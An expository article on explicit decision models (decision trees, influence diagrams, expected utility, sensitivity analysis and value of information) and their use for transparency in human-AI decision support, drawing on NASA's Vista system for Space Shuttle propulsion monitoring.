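# Explicit Decision Models and Transparency in Human-AI Decision Support

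## Decisions set out as alternatives, probabilities and utilities

Decision analysis is the discipline of writing a decision down as a model and using it to advise the person who has to choose. A decision model consists of the actions open to that person, the probabilities of what may happen, and a number for how much the person values each result. People have built such models for problems as different as monitoring Space Shuttle engines and diagnosing breast cancer. Because the parts are lists and numbers, a computer can work on them too, which makes the method attractive to designers of decision support systems, which inform, advise or check a person who makes the final choice.

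In *Human Elements of Team Decision Making*, a chapter of *Complex Operational Decision Making in Networked Systems of Humans and Machines* (2014), a US National Research Council committee argued that taking a complex decision apart makes people's choices more consistent from one case to the next and gives "more transparency in the reasoning and judgments used to choose those actions". The committee said this transparency lets machines use the same parts, both to make decisions and to support the people who make them. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center sponsored the study.

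That passage contains two claims that need different kinds of support. The claim that a machine can compute with the parts is close to true by construction, as a little arithmetic will show. Only observing people can settle whether the parts also make reasoning transparent to them, and the committee cited no such observations there. Its one reference is to *Smart Choices*, a practical guide published in 1999 by Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa. According to the preface, the study also fell short of the in-depth technical work first planned, and the members had no shared vocabulary. One of the fourteen members, Ross Shachter of Stanford, had written software for solving decision models (National Research Council, *Committee Biographies*, 2014), so the passage probably reflects how decision analysts see their own discipline.

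### The parts of a decision

Suppose a spacecraft is partway through an engine burn when a warning light comes on. The light may indicate a real fault or a failed sensor. The crew can continue the burn or stop it. Having seen the light, they put the probability of a real fault at 0.2. If they continue and there is no fault, the mission goes as planned, an outcome they value at 100. If they continue and the fault is real, they lose the engine, an outcome they value at 0. If they stop, they lose part of the mission whether or not the fault is real, and they value that outcome at 70.

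Continuing and stopping are the alternatives, the actions open to the decision maker. The 0.2 is a probability in the Bayesian sense, a degree of belief. The engine either has a fault or does not, and the probability describes what the crew know about it. A ground team with better data could assign a different probability without either side being mistaken. New observations change the probability, and with enough relevant data the starting belief hardly matters.

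The 100, 70 and 0 are utilities, numbers for how much the decision maker values each outcome. Only the ends of the scale are arbitrary, and here the crew have set the best outcome at 100 and the worst at 0. A utility of 70 for stopping then means that they would be indifferent between stopping and a gamble with a 70% chance of finishing the burn safely and a 30% chance of losing the engine.

To compare the alternatives, the crew (or a computer) takes each one in turn, multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, and adds up the results. The sum is the alternative's expected utility.

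| Alternative | No fault (probability 0.8) | Fault (probability 0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | 0 | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80 |
| Stop | 70 | 70 | 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 70 = 70 |

Continuing has an expected utility of 80, against 70 for stopping. The crew have said that a 70–30 gamble is as good as stopping, and after seeing the light they face an 80–20 gamble, which is better. Some people will feel that this takes a one-in-five chance of losing an engine too lightly. If they would still rather stop, they value stopping at more than 80 and should record that. The same numbers can be used to calculate how probable a fault would have to be for stopping to be the better choice, and what it would be worth to know for certain before choosing.

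Wellman, Breese and Goldman (1992), in *From knowledge bases to decision models*, gave the standard justification for choosing acts by their average utility rather than by the worst case or some other rule. Their basic elements are acts, outcomes, the probability of each outcome given each act, and a ranking of the resulting gambles from most to least desirable. Utilities are not among these elements, but if the ranking obeys the axioms of decision theory, a utility function exists such that the preferred act is always the one with the highest expected utility. The rule therefore follows from consistency among a person's own preferences, and it does not ensure that those preferences are wise or the probabilities accurate.

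If the crew continue and the fault turns out to be real, they have made a good decision and had a bad outcome. By their own estimate, this will happen one time in five. The National Research Council's committee likewise distinguished the quality of a decision, which depends on the reasoning behind it, from the quality of an outcome that was still uncertain when the decision was made. People find it hard to keep the two separate afterwards. The committee described a 1975 study in which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked one group to forecast how a number of situations would end, and they did no better than chance. A second group, who were told the actual endings, judged those endings likely and the others unlikely. A probability of 0.2 recorded before the event can help an accident investigator counter that kind of hindsight.

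The decision frame is the context that determines which alternatives and uncertainties belong in the model. The crew's frame has two alternatives. If the spacecraft could also feed its fuel to a different engine, no calculation on the table above would reveal that option. Wellman and colleagues traced the main limitations of decision models to the method's assumption that someone has already formulated the problem. The National Academies committee behind the 2014 study also acknowledged in its introduction that machines cannot consider the full range of options, partly because their sensors and databases do not cover every contingency, and partly because nobody can foresee every variable that people may think important.

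The example has a real counterpart. Horvitz and Barry (2013), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, described Vista, software that went into service at NASA's Mission Control Center in 1993 to help flight engineers watch the Space Shuttle's propulsion systems. When something went wrong during a critical burn, the engineer had to decide whether to continue, to halt, or to redirect fuel to other engines in one of several ways. Continuing with a bad engine could destroy the engine or the whole Shuttle. Halting early was dangerous as well, since a Shuttle short of its target velocity might have to ditch in the ocean. (The flat 70 for stopping is kinder than the real thing.)

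Vista's designers also gave much attention to false alarms. Their model included the ways sensors fail, because experienced engineers look for signs of failure, such as a reading that rises and falls in a regular wave or one that climbs when physics allows the quantity only to fall. Because the best action now may be a poor one in a minute, they made the expected utility of each action a function of the delay before someone took it.

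### Drawing the decision: trees and influence diagrams

A decision tree lays the parts out from left to right in the order of events. A square marks a choice and a circle marks an uncertainty. For the engine burn, the tree starts with a square and two branches. The branch for stopping ends at 70. The branch for continuing leads to a circle, which splits into "no fault" (0.8, ending at 100) and "fault" (0.2, ending at 0). The analyst solves the tree from right to left. Each circle takes the average of its branches, weighted by probability, and each square takes the value of its best branch. Here the circle and the square both get 80.

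Analysts roll back a decision tree by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results for each option. *Decision Structuring Aid* (Merkhofer, Miller and colleagues, 1977), a report for the US Navy, applies this method to an invented crisis in which a naval commander must neutralise an island airfield by air strike or by blockade. The simplest tree has one uncertainty, whether a country called Orange responds by attacking the task force. After a strike, the probability of an attack is 0.25, and the values are −65 if it comes and −35 if it does not. After a blockade, the probability is 0.1 and the values are −89 and −62. Rolling back gives about −43 for the strike and −65 for the blockade. The blockade scores worse even though it is less likely to provoke an attack, and a reader can trace this to the −62 assigned to a blockade that meets no attack.

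Merkhofer and colleagues acknowledged that the effort of building a decision tree rests on a "belief" that values computed from the tree are more accurate than those a decision maker would give if asked about each alternative directly. They offered no experiment to support this belief. For transparency, they relied on reports from practice that decision makers in companies and government often said a tree let them "see" their decisions. The 2014 argument's claims about accuracy and transparency had therefore both been made by 1977, with much the same support.

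Decision trees quickly become hard to read because each new uncertainty multiplies the branches. Ten uncertainties with two possible results each give 1,024 end points for every alternative. An influence diagram avoids this growth by drawing each uncertainty only once. Rectangles represent decisions, circles or ovals represent uncertain quantities, and a separate value node holds the utilities.

The engine burn needs four nodes: a circle for the fault, a circle for the warning light, a rectangle for the choice and a node for value. An arrow's meaning depends on the node it points to.

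- The arrow from the fault to the light ends in an uncertain quantity. It means that the probability of the light coming on depends on whether there is a fault.
- The arrow from the light to the choice ends in a decision. It means that the crew will have seen the light when they choose.
- The arrows from the fault and from the choice to the value node mean that the utility depends on both.

The missing arrows matter as much as the ones drawn. No arrow runs from the fault to the choice, because the crew cannot observe the fault itself. No arrow runs from the choice to the fault either, because deciding to continue does not change whether the engine was already faulty. An engineer on the ground who thinks that continuing could *cause* a fault can point to that second missing arrow as the source of the disagreement.

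Each circle in the diagram has a table of probabilities that the diagram does not show. Wellman and colleagues gave one for a similar problem, an airline's choice between replacing a smoking engine and trying to repair it on the aircraft. If a bearing on a DC-10 has failed, their table gives a probability of 0.75 of a report of heavy smoke, 0.20 of moderate smoke and 0.05 of none; if the bearing is sound, the figures are 0.01, 0.10 and 0.89. A reader who agrees with every arrow in the diagram may still disagree with these numbers.

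A computer can solve an influence diagram once all the tables are filled in, the utilities are set, the decisions are in order and the arrows form no loop. At first, this required converting the diagram into a tree. Shachter's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986) gave an algorithm that works directly on the diagram and finds the best policy, which specifies what to choose for each thing the decision maker might have observed. This allowed the person and the machine to work from the same representation.

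### A form for computers and people

Howard, Matheson and colleagues (2006) recalled in *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* that analysts first used an influence diagram in 1973, to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to estimate the value of information collected by the US Defense Intelligence Agency. There were too many possible scenarios for an ordinary tree, and the diagrams were meant to produce smaller trees that needed fewer probabilities. The analysts then noticed that the diagrams had the unplanned benefit of making it easier for analysts, experts and policy makers to talk to one another.

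The idea developed further in a project to automate decision analysis, for which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) gave the Stanford Research Institute a $155,000 contract in 1974. *Software Development for Decision Analysis* (Miller, 1974) reported on the project's first months. The main task was to classify decision problems as a basis for a set of computer aids. The institute's analysts reviewed more than fifty of their past projects and judged that the initial structuring of the problem and the evaluation of complex models were the hardest tasks and the most likely to gain from automation. The project's internal papers included an October 1974 memo by Miller called "Coalescence and Influence Diagrams", in which coalescence meant the removal of redundant parts of a tree.

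There was also a commercial reason for automating. Human decision analysts were slow, and *An Interactive Computer Aiding System for Group Decision Making* (1978) noted that they usually knew far less about the subject than their clients did, so the two sides spent much of their time educating each other.

Ronald Howard and James Matheson described influence diagrams in full in a 1981 technical report, which was hard to obtain until a journal printed it 24 years later. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagrams*, presented the diagram as a formal description that computers can handle and that is "easily understood by people in all walks of life". Horvitz (2005), introducing the reprint in *From the Guest Editor*, similarly wrote that the computer would take over the tedious bookkeeping and people would get a more human language for stating and revising their problems. These judgements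 come from the inventors and an admirer and draw on long practice, but one would have to test how well people in all walks of life understand the diagrams.

Artificial intelligence researchers disagreed about how much their field owed to influence diagrams. Boutilier (2005), in *The Influence of Influence Diagrams on Artificial Intelligence*, called their impact substantial. Pearl (2005), in *Influence Diagrams*, thought the original version had only a mild influence on automated reasoning because it lacked the formal groundwork that would have made probabilities modular and inference efficient. Research on the diagrams continues, and Terho, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams*, worked on faster ways to solve them.

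### Three things a person might see

Transparency is how far a person can see what a system is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. When a computer gives advice based on a decision model, a person might be able to see the parts of the model, the calculation, or only what the designers put on the screen. A person can see one of these without the others, and people arguing about transparent machines often switch from one to another.

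The parts are transparent in the sense that the crew can read the 0.2, the 70 and the arrows, and object to any of them. The 2014 committee had this in mind in its discussion of human error, which uses the parts to list the mistakes a person can make: misreading the situation, overlooking an action, missing an outcome, misjudging its likelihood, or misjudging how good or bad it would be. Two people who disagree about continuing the burn can use that list to find where they differ.

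Being able to see a model's parts is different from being able to follow its calculation. In the engine example, the calculation takes one line and anybody can check it. Terho and colleagues, however, turn the diagram into a mixed-integer linear program, a large system of linear constraints in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, and use a solver to search for the best policy. An operator could inspect every input to such a program and still learn almost nothing from watching the solver's steps. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (2026), on how to design combinations of people and AI, divides transparency differently. It uses "process transparency" for the degree to which a system can make its reasoning accessible, which includes both the parts and the calculation, while "outcome transparency" concerns how the system handles uncertainty.

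Designers choose what the screen shows, and showing everything is seldom the right choice. Before Vista, Shuttle engineers' displays were crowded with readings, which was a burden in a crisis, especially for trainees. Vista stayed in the background until the probability of a problem passed a small threshold. It then listed the possible faults by likelihood, with a graph of their probabilities, and the possible actions by expected utility. It also enlarged the panel for the engine in trouble and kept the others compact, without moving any of them, so that engineers knew where to look. They could still call up any hidden reading by hand. Horvitz and Barry defended the filtering in the model's own terms, arguing that reading takes time and that delay during a failing burn reduces utility. Users saw the actions ranked but had to take the utilities behind the ranking largely on trust.

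A screen can also show reasons without a decision model behind it. *Visible Reasoning* (2026), by researchers at Amazon Web Services, describes a display for AI agents that call on outside tools, such as a search service or a database, before they answer. A separate program, which takes no part in the agent's reasoning, scores how much each tool influenced the answer and ranks the tools. The user can remove a tool and run the request again. When the researchers removed tools to test the scores, the ranking did track what the answer depended on. But the list contains no probabilities or utilities, so a user who dislikes the advice can reject a source but has no numerical estimates to dispute. Of 50 practitioners and students who evaluated the display, 92% approved of it, but this doesn't show whether it helped them make better choices.

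## What a machine can compute from a decision model

Once someone has filled in the tables behind an influence diagram, a computer can work out which action to recommend, how far each number could move before that recommendation changed, how much another piece of information would be worth, and which readings to show on a person's screen. The engine burn example is small enough to do all of this by hand.

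### Solving the diagram

The earlier calculation started after the warning light had come on, using the crew's 0.2 probability of a fault. To solve the whole diagram, the computer has to start before the light comes on, with the numbers that produced that 0.2. Suppose that before the burn the crew put the probability of a fault at 0.05, and that the light comes on 95% of the time when there is a fault and 20% of the time when there is none. The probability of a fault and a lit light is then 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and the probability of a lit light without a fault is 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. The total probability of a lit light is 0.2375, so the probability of a fault when the light is on is 0.0475 / 0.2375 = 0.2.

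The computer works backwards, as on a decision tree, to find the better alternative for each thing the crew might see. With the light on, continuing has an expected utility of 80, compared with 70 for the alternative, as before. With the light off, the probability of a fault is about 0.003, and continuing has an expected utility of nearly 100, compared with 70. The computer then averages the better results, weighted by the probabilities that the light is on or off. The resulting policy is to continue in either case, with an expected utility of 95.

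Jensen, Jensen and Dittmer (2013), in *From Influence Diagrams to Junction Trees*, set out the same procedure for any number of decisions. The computer sums over unknowns, weighted by probability, and maximises over decisions, going back through time. It begins with the quantities that nobody will observe before the last decision, then takes that decision, then whatever people observe just before it, and so on. For one observation O, one decision D and one hidden quantity H, the result is

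Σ over O of [ max over D of ( Σ over H of P(O, H) × u(D, H) ) ]

where u is the utility. The order matters because, in general, one cannot swap a sum with a maximisation. Take the moment after the light has come on. If the computer picked the best action for each state of the engine first and averaged afterwards, it would get 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 70 = 94 instead of 80. That is the score of a crew who know whether the engine is faulty.

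Listing every combination of events soon becomes impossible, so solution methods work with small tables. To remove a variable, the computer multiplies all the tables that include it, then sums or maximises over its values. This leaves a new table covering every variable that shared a table with the removed one, and its size grows exponentially with the number of variables it covers. Jensen and colleagues gave an example with four decisions and twelve unknowns. If each had two possible values, the full table would have 65,536 entries, but their method never needs more than five variables in one table, or 32 entries.

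Computing time therefore depends less on how many variables a diagram has than on how densely they are connected. A diagram with a dozen sensor readings that all bear on one choice takes longer to solve than a long chain of events. The usual measure of this density is treewidth, which is low for graphs that resemble a tree. According to *The Complexity of Approximately Solving Influence Diagrams* (2012), most algorithms for finding the best strategy take time at least exponential in the treewidth. The paper also reports that the problem can be NP-hard (nobody knows a fast method that works for every case) even when the treewidth is two and no variable takes more than three values.

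Terho and colleagues tested how large a decision problem current solvers can handle. In one problem, an oil prospector can commission geological tests before deciding whether to drill. Each test adds a decision (whether to pay for it) and an unknown (its result). With six tests, their new method took about 10 seconds on average, compared with 13 minutes for a method based on junction trees and half an hour for an older one. With seven tests, only the new method finished, in under two minutes. With eight, it ran out of memory and the other two exceeded the one-hour time limit.

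Dividing uncertain quantities into more levels also increases computing time. In a second problem, about maintaining a turbine, the new method needed a tenth of a second when each uncertain quantity had two possible levels and more than 18 minutes when each had six. Terho and colleagues warned that such limits can force analysts to use coarser levels than they would like, making the advice less accurate. When a diagram shows only "low, medium, high", those levels may have been chosen to keep the computation manageable.

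Engineers can prepare a decision model for emergencies by doing most of the computation in advance. In *Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits*, Bhattacharjya and Shachter (2012) compiled the diagram into a fixed network of additions, multiplications and maximisations, which a computer can evaluate quickly whenever new readings arrive. Mengshoel, Darwiche and Uckun also favoured compiled models for telling failed sensors from failed components on a spacecraft, because the running times are short and predictable.

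Solving a diagram can also show which observations a person may ignore. In the example from Jensen and colleagues, two readings arrive before the second decision. The algorithm detects from the graph that one of them is irrelevant to that decision, although it matters for the next one. An operator under pressure could use that fact without following the arithmetic.

### How far a number can move before the advice changes

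If p is the probability of a fault once the light is on, continuing is worth 100 × (1 − p) and stopping is worth 70, so the two are equal when p is 0.3. The crew's estimate is 0.2, but the advice to continue would stand for any value below 0.3. This threshold is often more useful in an argument than the recommendation itself, because it shows whether a disagreement about p affects the decision. If the crew say 0.15 and the ground team say 0.25, both estimates favor continuing. If the ground team say 0.35, their estimate favors stopping, and the two teams need to discuss the difference.

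This kind of check is called sensitivity analysis. Bhattacharjya and Shachter wrote that it is usually needed because data are scarce, experts have to use judgement, and decision makers are unsure of their own preferences. Their method relies on expected utility being a straight line in any one probability, for a given strategy, when the other probabilities are held constant. A point and a slope are enough to determine that line. One pass up through the compiled network gives the point, and passes back down give the slopes for all the numbers in the model. The computer can then find where two strategies have equal expected utility without solving the problem again for every trial value. *Three new sensitivity analysis methods for influence diagrams* (2012) extended the approach to a decision maker's aversion to risk.

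Numbers further back in the model can affect the decision in less obvious ways. The crew's 0.2 probability of a fault depends on the light's false-alarm rate of 20%. If that rate were lower, a lit light would be stronger evidence of a fault, and the probability would rise nonlinearly. It reaches 0.3 at a false-alarm rate of about 12%, and at any lower rate the crew should stop the burn. A disagreement about whether to stop could therefore come from a disagreement about the light's maintenance record.

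Checking one number at a time can also make the advice look less sensitive to error than it is. On its own, the probability of a fault can rise from 0.2 to 0.3, or the utility of stopping from 70 to 80, before the advice changes. But if the probability is 0.25 and the utility of stopping is 76, stopping already has the higher expected utility, 76 to 75, though neither number has reached its limit. Analysts can vary several numbers together, but the results are harder to draw and explain. Either analysis shows how far off the estimates can be before the advice changes, but the crew must still judge how likely an error of that size is.

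### What it is worth to know more

The value of information is the rise in expected utility from learning something before choosing. If the crew could learn for certain whether the engine was faulty, they would continue when it was sound and stop when it was not. The swapped calculation showed that this policy has an expected utility of 94, compared with 80 for acting now, so perfect knowledge of the fault is worth 14 points on their scale. Adding the missing arrow from the fault to the choice in the influence diagram and solving it again gives the same result. No sensor reading or expert opinion about the fault could be worth more than 14 points, since none could reveal more than whether the engine is faulty.

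Real sensors are imperfect. Suppose the engine has a backup sensor that sounds an alarm in 90% of cases with a fault and 10% of cases without a fault.

| Backup sensor | Probability | Chance of a fault after the reading | Better choice | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.26 | 0.69 | Stop | 70 |
| Silence | 0.74 | 0.03 | Continue | 97.3 |

Averaging the last column gives 0.26 × 70 + 0.74 × 97.3 = 90.2, so the sensor is worth 10.2 points. If waiting for its reading lowered the score by 12 points whatever the crew did next, the average would fall to 78.2, and they would do better to continue at once. A machine can therefore calculate from the model whether the crew should wait for more data.

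A reading that cannot change the choice has no value, however accurate it is. For example, the warning light quadruples the crew's estimate of the risk, but they continue whether it is lit or not, so it has no value on its own in the original diagram.

When a reading carries a penalty, it is worth taking only if the decision is close. With a delay penalty of 5 points, the crew should consult the backup sensor when the probability of a fault is between about 0.12 and 0.65. Below that range they should continue without waiting, and above it they should stop without waiting.

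Doctors face the same pair of thresholds when they choose between withholding treatment, ordering a test and treating straight away. Charitos and van der Gaag (2012), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks*, studied a model of pneumonia in intensive-care patients on ventilators, using thresholds of 0.12 and 0.64 for illustration. For one patient on the fourth day, the model gave a probability of pneumonia of 0.134, just inside the range for testing. This result depended partly on the probability that a patient with pneumonia has a raised white-cell count, which was set at 0.7 in the model. If the true figure were below 0.676, the advice would change to withholding antibiotics without a test. Charitos and van der Gaag concluded that the decision was not very robust to this number. Few doctors could tell a frequency of 70% from one of 67% by experience,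 and they could not see from the figure 0.134 alone that the advice depended on the difference.

The pneumonia model represents a patient's condition day by day and uses the same parameter each day. As a result, the probability of pneumonia may rise and then fall as that parameter increases, so the values that leave the advice unchanged can form several separate intervals. A display that showed a single safe range for each parameter would then be wrong.

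For an ideal reasoner, free information never has a negative value. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard reason, that the decision maker can always ignore it. The result holds on average over all possible readings, and it assumes that the decision maker reads instantly and draws exactly the right conclusion, which people at a control desk do not do.

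### Choosing what to show

At a conference in August 1995, Horvitz and Barry proposed applying the same calculation to a screen. The machine in a control room already has the readings, so it does not have to average over what they might be. It has to decide which of them to put in front of an engineer. (Designers of Pathfinder, a medical diagnosis program, had earlier worked on simplifying its reasoning for users.)

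Horvitz and Barry called their basic measure the expected value of revealed information, or EVRI. Let E stand for the readings already on the screen and e for some additional ones. Let a(E) be the action that looks best to somebody who has seen only E. Then

EVRI = EU[a(E + e)] − EU[a(E)]

where EU is the expected utility of an action given *all* the data the machine holds. The engineer chooses on partial evidence, and the computer scores the choice on the complete evidence. If the extra readings would not change the choice, EVRI is zero.

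EVRI can also be negative, even when the extra reading is true. Suppose the backup sensor is sounding its alarm, but the machine also has the sensor's recent trace, which is perfectly flat and shows that the sensor is stuck. A stuck sensor gives no information about the engine, so the probability of a fault given all the data is still 0.2.

| On the screen | Chance of a fault on that evidence | Engineer's choice | Expected utility on all the data |
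|---|---|---|---|
| Light only | 0.20 | Continue | 80 |
| Light and alarm | 0.69 | Stop | 70 |
| Light, alarm and flat trace | 0.20 | Continue | 80 |

Adding only the alarm to the screen has an EVRI of −10. It makes the decision worse even though the sensor is sounding and the engineer reasons correctly from what is on the screen. The alarm would still be worth having over many burns, but on this occasion it misleads the engineer, and the machine can compute this from the evidence it has.

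The table also shows that the value of a reading depends on what else the engineer has seen. The flat trace is worth 10 points to an engineer who has seen the alarm and nothing to one who has not. A computer would have to compare every combination of readings to be sure of finding the best display, and thirty readings make more than a billion combinations. Horvitz and Barry therefore suggested shortcuts, such as judging predefined clusters of related data or considering one addition at a time.

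Horvitz and Barry's second measure subtracts the value lost during the time spent reading, and the computer looks for the set of readings with the highest net value. Suppose that on another day the complete data put the probability of a fault at 0.7, so that stopping is worth 70 points and continuing 30. An engineer who sees only the light would continue. Adding a pressure trace would make that engineer stop, a gain of 40 points. The trace is worth showing if the delay from studying it loses 15 points, which leaves a net value of 25, but not if the delay loses 45. Losses of this size are plausible in a failing burn. Horvitz and Barry plotted an expert's probabilities that the engine would be damaged, or would throw shrapnel, over just five seconds of continued burning.

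Both measures assume an engineer who reasons like the machine's own model and differs only in how much of the data is visible. The third measure, the expected value of displayed information (EVDI), drops this assumption. In place of the single best action it uses a model of the user, which gives the probability of each action the person might take after seeing a given screen:

EVDI = Σ over a of P(a | E + e) × EU(a, t(E + e)) − Σ over a of P(a | E) × EU(a, t(E))

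Here t is the time the person spends reading. In the stuck-sensor example, ignoring delay, a trainee who sees only the light continues 90% of the time, which gives an expected value of 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 70 = 79. When shown both the alarm and the flat trace, the trainee fails to recognise a stuck sensor and stops 80% of the time, which gives 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 70 = 72. The two readings therefore have an EVDI of 72 − 79 = −7, although their EVRI is zero.

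To model Shuttle trainees, Horvitz and Barry asked people who trained flight engineers to start from the expert diagnostic network, remove the distinctions that trainees did not yet make, and reassess the probabilities. The trainers were comfortable doing this. Modeling how trainees' beliefs led to actions was harder, because one cannot assume that people combine probabilities and utilities as the theory prescribes, and the choice of method remained open. Horvitz and Barry judged EVRI the better measure for live missions, where only experts made the decisions, and EVDI more promising for training.

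Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, estimate what information a person lacks without modelling their beliefs. Using a record of the person's past decisions and the outcomes, they compare the best score achievable from the decisions alone with the best score achievable from the decisions and an additional signal. In their example, a person deciding whether to take an umbrella loses 50 by carrying it on a dry day and 100 by being caught in the rain without it. If knowing the temperature doesn't improve the best score, either temperature is irrelevant to rain or the person has already taken it into account. The method needs many recorded decisions, so it suits radiology better than rare engine failures. Its estimate is an upper limit because it assumes perfect use of the new signal.

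People may also draw conclusions from the choice of what to show. An engineer who knows that a panel grows only when something is wrong can infer a problem from a larger panel. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, distinguished "sophisticated" readers, who account for the rule that selected the information, from "naive" ones, who take the information at face value. A selection rule designed for sophisticated readers can work like a code, letting them infer the missing information from what was left out, but there is no limit to how badly it can mislead naive readers. Finding the best such rule is also NP-hard, whereas finding the best selection for naive readers is manageable as long as few items are shown. Guo and Spiess recommended designing for naive readers.

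A test of this approach used records of about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis–St. Paul and simulated readers, who had to infer a home's characteristics from the ones on display. Choosing up to ten features separately for each home cut the error by more than half compared with always showing the same ten, and also did better than showing all 43 features other than the price. This shows that more information can be worse for a reader with a simplified picture of the world. The result is limited because no real readers took part, and because the algorithm had access to the right answers and picked the features that would bring the reader's guess closest to them.

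EVRI also depends on the machine being right. It scores every display against the machine's complete model, so a reading has positive value only if it moves the person towards the machine's answer. Horvitz and Barry suggested, among other uses, searching for the smallest set of readings that supports the action the model rates best. This keeps the display small and quick to read, but if the model is wrong, the engineer sees accurate readings that all support the wrong action. A reading that would let the engineer discover the error has no positive value. The engineer can call up hidden readings by hand, but this helps only if they already suspect a problem.

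### Vista at Mission Control

Horvitz and Barry developed these measures while building Vista, the Space Shuttle software described earlier. Horvitz, Ruokangas and colleagues described its first version, a prototype, in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to the Display of Information for Time-Critical Decisions*. The prototype listed possible faults twice, once by likelihood and once by urgency. It calculated urgency by multiplying each fault's probability by a flight controller's estimate of the cost of delay. A fault with a 10% probability and a delay cost of 50 would rank as more urgent than one with a 40% probability and a delay cost of 5. Clicking on a fault brought up graphs of the trends that controllers used to confirm it.

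*Vista Goes Online*, by Barry, Horvitz and colleagues, describes the second version, which ran on live data from the spacecraft. This version covered the two large engines that put the Shuttle into orbit and brought it out again. For each engine, a network of probabilities linked possible faults in the tanks, valves, engine and sensors to readings of pressure, temperature, quantity and valve position. The program turned each reading into a word such as "low" or "nominal" and recalculated all the probabilities whenever a word changed.

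The program then compared four actions: continue the burn, stop it, or switch to one of two backup configurations. It scored each by expected utility, as in the engine-burn table. The utilities came from a survey of all the controllers responsible for monitoring these burns and reflected what Barry and colleagues called the "gut feeling" of experienced staff. Controllers used menus to enter whether the burn was critical, whether it had to reach a minimum target, and what backup equipment still worked, and each combination of answers had its own set of utilities.

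Controllers saw the results as bar charts. The chart of faults showed a short summary by group when no fault was likely. If the probability of any fault passed a threshold, which controllers could set with a slider, the program showed the full list instead.

Another slider set a probability above which the program stopped updating. Some faults look clear at first but later resemble something else, and the designers considered the first impression more reliable. The setting protects a good early diagnosis, but the bars on the screen may then leave out the latest evidence, so a controller has to know that the program has frozen them.

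This version entered service in 1993, after laboratory validation of the prototype. It managed its displays with thresholds and predefined layouts. EVRI came later, in a prototype of a third version that used colour to highlight the most valuable readings. In 1995 the team expected that version to be certified for flight within a year.

There is little evidence that Vista helped anyone. Horvitz and colleagues reported that the propulsion team reviewed the prototype with enthusiasm. Barry and colleagues wrote that the probabilities and utilities had worked "extremely well" in rigorous tests. Horvitz and Barry reported enthusiasm from both experts and trainees. None of the three papers gives a measurement of whether controllers decided faster or more accurately with Vista than without it, and no later evaluation seems to have been published. Vista shows that a team could build a decision model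 of a real emergency, run it on live data and persuade demanding users to adopt it. Evidence of effects on people's decisions has to come from experiments with other systems.

### What a correct calculation cannot repair

All these computations take the diagram as given, so the computer will still produce a precise answer if the diagram leaves something out.

A missing variable is the most direct case. If the model of the engine burn had no node for a stuck sensor, the computer would make the same mistake as the partly informed engineer: it would put the probability of a fault at 0.69 and recommend stopping. Barry and colleagues assumed that the possible faults and the valid responses to them were known in advance. A network built this way divides all the probability among the listed faults. An unlisted fault gets none, and its symptoms raise the probability of whichever listed fault they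 most resemble. Sensitivity analysis offers little protection because it varies only the numbers already in the model. Horvitz and Barry recognised the problem and hoped to build systems that could judge when their models were incomplete and when a person was likely to know better.

Omitting an alternative, such as feeding the fuel to another engine, distorts both the recommendation and the calculated value of information. Suppose using the other engine is worth 88 whether or not the first is faulty. That beats continuing, which is worth 80, and lowers the value of perfect knowledge from 14 points to 9.6, because the crew now have a good option that works either way. A crew who had overlooked the other engine might wait for a test that was no longer worth waiting for. The forum post *Value of Information: Four Examples* includes a similar point about choosing a career, where finding the options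 is probably harder than picking one.

A missing dependence is harder to notice, because every number in the model can be right by itself. The backup sensor was worth 10.2 points on the assumption that its false alarms were independent of the warning light's. Suppose the two share some wiring, so that when the light comes on without a fault, the backup sensor also sounds 60% of the time instead of 10%. The alarm is then such weak evidence that the crew should ignore it, and the sensor is worth nothing. If they still believe the 10% figure, they will stop whenever it sounds, and their expected utility will fall to 78.2, which is lower than the 80 they had without the sensor.

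*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* similarly concluded, in general terms, that the value of each additional source of information can fall very quickly when the sources tend to err together. Amin and colleagues applied the idea to a person advised by an AI system. If a doctor and the system both rely on the same test result, the doctor may treat the system's recommendation as new evidence and so count the result twice. In their mathematical model, when the person and the system share a moderate amount of information, a weak system makes the person's decisions worse, and only a sufficiently capable one improves them. When they share most of their information, the advice never improves the person's decisions.

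An influence diagram could show the shared wiring as one more circle, with arrows to the light and the backup sensor. A technician who has worked on the engine could notice that this circle is missing without knowing how to solve the diagram.

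## Where the probabilities and utilities come from

The engine crew was given its numbers. In a real project, analysts might get a false-alarm rate from maintenance records, but a rare fault leaves few records, and the value of losing part of a mission isn't recorded anywhere. Analysts fill such gaps by elicitation, which means questioning a person (or, more recently, a language model) to obtain probabilities or utilities. How they ask the questions affects the answers.

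### Asking for a probability

The quickest method is to ask an engineer how likely a fault is, but the engineer may have no clear sense of how 5% differs from 10%. A reference bet makes the number concrete. The analyst offers an imaginary prize, which the engineer can win by betting either that the engine has a fault or that a spinner will land on the red part of a wheel. The engineer prefers the wheel when half of it is red, and the bet on the fault when almost none of it is. The analyst adjusts the red area until the engineer doesn't care which bet to take, and if that happens at 5%, the probability is 0.05. The method works less well for very small probabilities, because the red area is too small to see, and for people who have a stake in the event, such as an engineer who maintains the engine and may dislike betting on its failure at any odds.

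Some questions are easier to answer in pieces. An engineer asked only how likely a warning light is to come on would have to average mentally over the cases with and without a fault. Decision analysts instead ask for the probability in each case and let the computer combine the answers, a method they call "extending the conversation."

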